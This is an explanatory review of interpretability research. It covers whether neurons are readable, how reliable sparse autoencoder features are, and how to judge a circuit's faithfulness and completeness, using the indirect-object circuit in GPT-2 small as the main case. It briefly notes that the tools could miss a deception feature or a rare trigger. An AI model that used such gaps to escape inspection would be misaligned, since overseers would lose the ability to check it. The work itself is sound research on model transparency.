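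All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the answer. This is a reason to give extra weight to tests by outsiders. Some outsiders have since checked part of the work.

#### Removing weak activations

Weak activations are the hardest to describe, so the researchers first checked how much they matter. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router had chosen and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2 per cent of activations and raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss had been 2 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, the increase would be 0.058 nats, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6 per cent less probability.

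The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the researchers left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's 512 neurons, the share of active neurons that the method kept rose from 7.8 per cent (320 of 4,096) to about 18 per cent (832 of 4,608). Ranking all 4,608 neurons together lowers the share to 12 per cent, or roughly 550 per layer, while keeping the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent.

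The finding still holds after this correction, but in a weaker form. A description of only a neuron's strong activations can cover most of what matters to the average prediction. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. A description limited to those ranges would leave out about 94 per cent of a neuron's activations, which are weak but could still matter in combination or on unusual text.

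#### Sorting a neuron's roles into modes

The researchers then asked how many roles each neuron plays. They sorted its inputs by circuit, because sorting by topic would have raised the problem of what counts as one concept. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used the result. They then clustered these small circuits into "modes", each of which corresponds to one of the neuron's roles.

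Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For instance, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. When several modes mattered, there were few enough to describe. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Texts belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way, so very different texts can share a mode and similar texts can belong to different ones. This makes the count less dependent on a reader's sense of what is related, but it still depends on how finely the clustering separates circuits and how accurately the tracing method estimates causes. A mode's share of the effect also depends on which texts are sampled. The tornado mode might be negligible in a general sample of the web but dominant in a collection of weather reports.

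#### Detection, simulation and writing new text

AI research agents ran experiments on each neuron and then described it in ordinary language. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways, and three of the tests best show how much a description can get right.

In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text, so the descriptions identify roughly the right subject. But random text is an easy comparison, because few random passages mention any American state, and a judge told that the Colorado neuron responds to "American states" would therefore do well. Passages about Utah, or about people whose surname is Colorado, would better test the description's precision.

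Despite the 95 per cent figure, most of the passages the judge flags in ordinary use could be false positives if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and that the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 in which it does not. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would be ones in which the neuron fires.

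Simulation is more demanding, because the judge has to predict the neuron's activation at every token. The researchers put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones, concentrating on text where the neuron is highly active, and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron they undid. In symbols, the score is

recovery = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L*)

where L₀ is the loss with the neuron ablated, Lₛ is the loss with the simulated values and L* is the lowest loss that this kind of replacement could achieve. The descriptions recovered 73 per cent. If ablating a neuron raised the loss on some passages by 0.10, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.08 of that, the simulated values would undo about 0.058.

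The 73 per cent recovery for single neurons is the best evidence that the descriptions capture what the model uses, since a description that tracked an irrelevant pattern would restore very little. But if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, the errors would add up, and the total would depend on whether they were related. If 10,000 errors of equal size were independent, their combined error would be about 100 times the size of one, but if they all pushed in the same direction, it would be 10,000 times the size. The single-neuron result therefore gives little idea of how well a model built entirely from descriptions would work.

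Finally, an AI model used the descriptions to write new text that would activate the neurons, and this text activated them more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that fit the sample only by coincidence would be unlikely to pass this test, because the model had to go beyond all the examples. But a description can pass and still be incomplete. Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to Colorado could write a passage that activates it very strongly and never discover that it also responds to tornadoes.

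Omitting a mode from the description would also do little harm in simulation if that mode were rare. This hardly matters for a claim about what the neuron usually does, but the most important test of a claim that it never does something else would be to search text as varied as possible for strong activations that the description fails to predict. The commenter testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects mainly to the choice of text in both Goodfire publications.

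### Describing what a neuron adds

Researchers usually describe a neuron by collecting text that makes it fire. They can also study what it contributes when it fires, which is easier in one respect because the neuron's output vector w is fixed and only the activation that multiplies it varies. Shone and Dunlap used this approach in their study of 23 November 2026 to answer three old objections to studying neurons.

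To read an output vector, they used a tool called the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. As *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* defines it, the lens applies a Jacobian, then the model's final rescaling step, then the matrix that turns the stream into scores for tokens. For a neuron's output, that gives

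scores = U · norm(J w)

The Jacobian J is a table of how much each number in the final stream changes when a number at the neuron's layer changes slightly. U is the final matrix. The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the neuron makes the model more likely to output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it helps to look at a neuron's output as well as its inputs. It is active when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would conclude that it represents computer security and the Bible, but in both cases it promotes "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. The neuron is also an example of a negative pole, since its gate is open only when its activation is negative, and it promotes "John" by adding −w.

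Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This partly answers the objection that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can have many triggers and still make one contribution. Researchers may need only the neuron's output to explain why the model said "John", but to predict when it will say "John", they still have to know what triggers the neuron.

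The second objection was that representations change from layer to layer, so a vector meaning "John" in one layer might mean something else ten layers later. The researchers tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This lets them compare neurons in different layers without a separate translation for each layer. The third objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. The researchers answered that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

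The lens may also miss what some neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts a model can verbalise as a small, privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron that helps with that processing, for example by tracking bracket depth in a program, may have an output that no list of tokens describes well. The 1 per cent figure is therefore most informative about neurons whose output a word can describe.

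A third group, at Transluce, had already found that neurons were more usable than their reputation suggested, without depending on Goodfire's methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that went from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the group found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by manipulating them. The results cover only a few well-defined tasks, so they support the usefulness of neurons more than any estimate of how many are readable.

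### Larger models need more neurons for each token

Even if individual neurons have simple descriptions, a researcher may have to consider a very large number of them. Tests by inneratom-ai covered 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use every MLP neuron on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. In all four dense families, the larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total.

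| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

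In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model, but these figures show no sign that the work of explaining one prediction levels off as models grow. The number also depends on more than size, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

Despite its title, "LLMs are not already clean" doesn't test whether neurons have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each token and all of them could be perfectly readable, or it could need only a thousand that nobody could describe. The researchers plan a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. Until someone runs such a study, the estimate rests on Goodfire's own audits, with indirect support from the work on outputs.

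The study raises a doubt about how readable the expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. These neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sent mostly programming text to one expert, that expert's neurons would look like programming specialists, regardless of how they would respond to other text. To check how much of the effect comes from this sorting, the researchers grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. In two models, neurons then looked almost as selective.

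Whether this is a problem depends on what the description is for. In normal operation, an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends, so a description based on those tokens is accurate for the model as it runs. But this evidence doesn't show that neurons in dense models are equally selective. The researchers have not run the check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on what the token is, so the effect there could be smaller.

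### Readable neurons do not make a readable model

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised Cammarata's essay and that a researcher at the company had called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists were less enthusiastic. In the *MIT Technology Review* report that *Media Monitor* summarised, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. According to the *International Business Times*, he also thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

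Potts responded to the essay about three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their tests. Given those tests, "hunch" is too harsh a word for the claim about strong activations. His other point still holds, because a reliable label for each neuron does not explain how the neurons work together.

The sharpest disagreement seems to be over numbers. *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Taken at face value, his figure is thousands of times lower than Cammarata's 90 per cent. Both could be right, however, because they may describe different things. Cammarata counts poles with one main job, and a list of such jobs could be nearly complete while the explanation built from it predicted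 almost none of the model's more difficult behaviour. A measure based on prediction would be more useful than either figure for judging how far partial understanding goes.

Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. That question would stay open even if he were entirely right about superposition. The post *suerposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways in which neurons can respond to unrelated things without it. In the simplest, the network has enough room for every feature but stores them in directions that don't line up with neurons. With two features, f₁ and f₂, and two neurons, the activations might be

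n₁ = (f₁ + f₂) / √2

n₂ = (f₁ − f₂) / √2

The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and a later layer can recover f₁ exactly by adding the two activations and dividing by √2. But each neuron responds to both features, so neither neuron has a simple description.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were both less complete and harder to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata's experience with improved architectures suggests that the result might not hold for newer networks. Still, it shows that neurons are not automatically the best units of explanation, and that researchers need to compare them with alternatives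 in each kind of model.

There are theoretical reasons to expect MLP neurons in transformers to be easier to interpret than other parts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. She reasons that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into subcomponents, which found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. One would expect more subcomponents than neurons if the layers used superposition to compute extra functions.

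The need to compress information is much greater in the residual stream, where every layer has to store its results. In Qwen3-32B, about 1.6 million neurons write to a stream with 5,120 entries per token, or 320 neurons per entry. Even if each neuron has a single function, the information the neurons write may overlap, and to know what the stream contains at a given token, a researcher would need some way to separate it.

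## How much of a model do extracted features leave unexplained?

Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for separating the overlapping information in a residual stream. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Those features left part of the activations unexplained, and GPT-4's predictions became much worse when activations reconstructed from the features replaced the real ones at a single layer. The gap had not closed by late 2026, and some of the usual scores had understated it.

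### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE approximates an activation vector x by adding up feature directions, d, from its dictionary and a constant vector, b. Its encoder calculates the strength, f, that each direction gets in the sum, x̂:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

For feature i, eᵢ is a list of encoder weights and cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect its activations at one location, and adjust all these values to minimise

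loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ controls its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features on every token, too many for anyone to interpret. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards.

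The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If one feature is present with true strength a and the SAE estimates it as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their TopK design keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error.

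An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how an MLP computed them. A transcoder has the same two parts, but researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

The features then replace the layer's neurons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that if researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features in different layers become linear, which makes circuits easier to trace. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

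*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a model whose MLPs are sparse by design, so the correct dictionary is known in advance. The transcoders did better on every measure in every configuration, even though they had to reproduce an output they weren't given. Cross-layer transcoders are hard to scale because the computation in a straightforward implementation grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and ordinary transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

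### Three ways to measure what is missing

The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. It compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

unexplained = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each SAE used fewer than 300 features on an average token and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in that layer's activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the largest SAE's features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use.

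Variance is an imperfect guide to importance, because a model may depend heavily on a small part of its activations. Researchers therefore also replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much its loss rises. They often report the result as a percentage, where 0 means the loss is as bad as when the activations are set to zero and 100 means it is as good as the original model's. On this scale, an SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2 per cent on GPT-4.

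Gao and colleagues considered that score misleading, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats per token, for example, a score of 98.2 per cent would still leave a rise of 0.18 nats, and the model would typically give the correct token about 16 per cent less probability. They preferred to ask how much training compute a model with the same loss would need. By that measure, replacing the activations at one layer with their reconstruction did about as much harm as cutting GPT-4's training compute by 90 per cent.

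Explained variance and loss can also rank SAEs differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a variant that explains less variance than ordinary SAEs but better preserves the model's predictions when researchers replace several layers at once. Neither measure tests whether people can understand the features. Gao and colleagues replaced feature strengths in GPT-2 small with values predicted from simple descriptions of token patterns. This explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens would, which is a weak baseline. They also found that many of their GPT-4 features were not yet specific to one thing.

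A third approach is to look for features that match concepts the model can clearly use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. For each concept, they took the five most active features, had Claude describe them, and asked a person to judge whether any description was specifically about that concept.

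Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. A dictionary with N live features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in every N tokens of text. For the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need roughly a billion live features. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all across every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

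An SAE that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent the concept by combining more general features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. But someone searching the SAE's dictionary for a "New York City" feature would not find one.

### Larger dictionaries reach a limit

The error falls predictably as dictionaries grow, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs. One part of it shrinks as the number of features increases, while the other depends only on k, the number of features active at once:

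remaining error = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The fitted curve implies that with 32 active features, even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 20 per cent of the variance unexplained. With 128 active features, the figure is about 18 per cent. The rest of the error shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features, halving it would take about 70 times as many features in the dictionary. These figures are rough because they extend the curve far beyond the SAEs that the researchers trained. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

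Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, using existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix B that predicts as much of the error as possible from the original activations:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

If an SAE leaves out some features, its error is the sum of those features, and a matrix can recover much of that sum from the SAE's input, x. We would therefore expect to find undiscovered features in the linear part of the error, Bx. The nonlinear part, r, is the rest of the error, which the matrix cannot predict.

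About half of the error was linear, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as SAEs got larger, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features did not change. Larger and smaller SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A more powerful encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear part. These differences are modest, but they all suggest that a larger SAE would find fewer ordinary features in the nonlinear part than in the linear part.

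### Features that split or absorb one another

The features an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. In the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, one feature represented San Francisco. It split into two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contained entirely new features, including some for earthquakes, so a higher count can mean wider coverage, finer distinctions or both. The number of features is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model researchers have explained.

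Absorption is a bigger problem because it makes a feature's description wrong in some cases. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activations on "short" contain two perpendicular directions, one for the initial letter and one for the word, each with strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can reproduce the same activations with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so unexplained variance and the model's loss would be the same in either case. A deception feature could similarly fail to activate on certain kinds of lie if the dictionary had separate features for them.

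More training data may not help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with very different amounts of data. In one set, a hundredfold increase in data raised the share of loss recovered only from 99.5 to 99.7 per cent, while a standard absorption score worsened from about 0.10 to 0.21.

### Different runs find different features

If an SAE discovered the model's own units, retraining it from a different random starting point should produce nearly the same dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur. Common features with clear meanings tend to be stable, and rare ones vary much more.

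Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on it. In the simplest setting, three kinds explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features; one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Real activations may differ from this artificial data, but the same check can't be run on a language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

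Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that seem most important can be the least stable between runs. They ranked the features of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The researchers traced the problem to massive activations, a few extremely large values that many transformers produce at certain tokens. These values can put almost all of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can build that direction from many different combinations of features, and each run produces a different one. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.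 But across whole dictionaries the share stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so the correction mainly made the top-ranked features more reliable.

### Has the gap closed?

The same dominant direction can make an SAE look nearly perfect. Suppose it accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly. Nearly all the error then lies in the other directions, which hold only 1 − w of the variance, so

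unexplained elsewhere ≈ total unexplained / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds about 99.9 per cent of the variance (w ≈ 0.999), and correcting for this multiplies the error by about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance in that model but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 per cent. Training the SAEs without the dominant direction reduced it by about a third in Qwen, to roughly 22 per cent, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they measured.

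These SAEs were small. The one for Qwen had 14,336 features and was trained on 5 million tokens, so a larger one would probably leave less unexplained. The correction also matters much less for some published dictionaries. It raises the error by only 2 to 5 per cent for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but roughly doubles it for Gemma Scope 2.

Researchers can reduce the error by training SAEs on a single domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that such SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models. This is useful to someone who cares about only one kind of text, but it doesn't give a better account of the whole model.

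The 2025 and 2026 results therefore show better tools and more accurate measurements, but extracted features still leave part of the model unexplained. These results are also hard to compare with the 2024 results because the models, dictionary sizes and measures all differ. The Google DeepMind team that released the most comprehensive open collection of tools like SAEs for Gemma 3 said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

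### What the unexplained part could be

Most of what the features leave unexplained seems to matter to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as one possible reason for the limit they found, and if the unexplained part were only noise with no effect on predictions, the features would already give an essentially complete account of what matters in a layer. But when Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error restored. Some of the error may come from the SAE itself, because an SAE can add things to x̂ that were never in x, and restoring the error removes them.

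Rare features are a better explanation for the linear part, because they would account for the missing London boroughs, the gains from training on one domain and the improvement with dictionary size. If they are the cause, researchers could trust most of the features they have, but the dictionary would be incomplete and so a poor basis for claiming that the model lacks a feature. A dictionary that lacks 40 per cent of the London boroughs could easily lack a feature for a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens.

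The most worrying possibility is structure that a sum of a few fixed directions describes badly, because this would also cast doubt on the features already found. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent certain concepts as positions on a circle. Suppose a model represented the time of day on a circle, and an SAE covered the circle with eight evenly spaced directions, using one at a time. The SAE would explain about 95 per cent of the variance. Researchers might label the features "early morning", "late morning" and so on without noticing that the model uses one continuous quantity. A second training run could place the eight directions at slightly different angles and so divide the day at different times, although both sets would lie in the same plane.

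A more extreme version of this may happen in real models. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that individual features often don't recur between runs, while the larger spaces they span mostly do. Researchers can then trust a conclusion about a group of related features more than one that depends on a single feature, and can check either by training a second SAE.

The error also varies between inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's training data activate more features and often have a larger reconstruction error. The average error on ordinary text may therefore understate the error on unusual prompts, which are often the ones safety researchers care about most. They can still measure the error on each prompt they study, and rely less on the extracted features when it is large.

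## How do we know how much of a behaviour a circuit explains?

Researchers can label neurons and features without knowing how they combine to produce a behaviour. To explain a behaviour, they look for a circuit, which they usually test by ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. A circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87 per cent of the model's performance on one simple task. Later researchers found that this percentage depends heavily on how it is measured, and that very different explanations can pass the same tests.

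### The indirect object identification circuit

The task is to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the school, John gave a ring to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule finds it: list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of just 79.7 per cent for the same model, perhaps because it also counts an answer as wrong when a third token ranks first. The circuit explains why the model ranks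 "Mary" above "John", but does not explain why it predicts a name at all.

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced one head's activation with its activation on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change affect only the part of the model they were studying. If this sharply changed the logit difference, they added the head to the circuit. They then looked for the heads that influenced those already added, and ended up with seven groups of heads.

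| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Find the first "John" from the second and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last token and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
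| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Supply the name if the name movers stop working |

The evidence for some of these roles is detailed. To test whether the name mover heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

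They also separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject"), one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. By patching in activations from altered sentences, they could reverse either signal. The results roughly fit the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, which means that the model now strongly preferred "John".

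### Faithfulness and the missing 13 per cent

To test the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences about three unrelated people. This removes information about which name appears twice but keeps the information that a name should come next. If F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's, the published gap of 0.46 gives

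F(C) / F(M) = (3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87 per cent

Circuits that make very different errors can have the same average score. Suppose the model scored 3.56 on every sentence. A circuit that scored 3.10 on every sentence would get 87 per cent, and so would one that matched the model on 93.5 per cent of sentences but favoured the wrong name just as strongly on the rest.

The test also left all 12 MLP layers running. The model could still do the task without any single one of them except the first, but ablating the other 11 together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The MLP layers therefore do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe. The 87 per cent is the combined performance of 12 unexplained MLP layers and 26 heads that the researchers had at least partly explained.

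A worse circuit can get a better score. A simpler version with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and a few other heads, scored within 0.1 of the full model. Removing only the negative name movers from the larger circuit raises its score to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56, so the simpler circuit probably did well because the effects of its omissions cancelled out.

### Heads that take over after an ablation

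Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the negative name movers had become less negative. The researchers chose to include eight backup heads. Four of these behave much like name movers even in the intact model. The others are more varied, and one normally copies "John".

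When one component of a network is disabled, others sometimes compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair or the "hydra effect". Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes this, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them, but they did not test the idea.

A component that produces most of a behaviour can seem unimportant when ablated, because other components may compensate for its loss, an effect called self-repair. Judged by ablation alone, the name movers would seem to contribute about 5 per cent of the behaviour. Path patching avoids this problem by holding the other heads at their original values, so they cannot compensate.

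### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a backup. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the full model respond in the same way to further damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit, they calculated

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In a complete circuit, this number is small for every K. If a circuit includes the name movers but not their backups, removing the name movers disables the circuit but not the full model, so the number is large.

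A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The researchers tried removing random subsets and then whole groups of heads, and found only small differences. They then searched for the worst case by repeatedly removing whichever head, from a random selection, most increased the difference. The difference reached as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's entire score. The sets that produced these large differences usually mixed heads from several groups, so the researchers couldn't tell what the circuit was missing.

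The simpler 13-head circuit did clearly worse than the larger circuit on random subsets and whole groups, but the two did about equally badly in the worst-case search. The completeness test was therefore good evidence that the larger circuit is a better explanation, and equally good evidence that it is incomplete.

Minimality is the opposite requirement, that a circuit should contain nothing irrelevant. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K that made v's contribution visible:

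minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed, but some barely did. With three of the four induction heads already removed, removing the last one reduced the score from 2.12 to 0.97. Removing one of the weakest backup heads changed it by about 0.04, or 1 per cent of the model's original score.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", to the middle of each passage. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", instead, the rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

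This evidence is useful because it goes beyond the sentences the researchers used to build the circuit, but it doesn't show that they fully understood the new case. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover, and the researchers accept that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a connection matters without revealing what information passes through it. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. A researcher first states what information each part of the circuit carries. She then replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input that shares this information but differs in other ways. If her account is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

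In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues tested their belief that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of a repeated name's first occurrence but not the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the position, the effect was at least 88 per cent.

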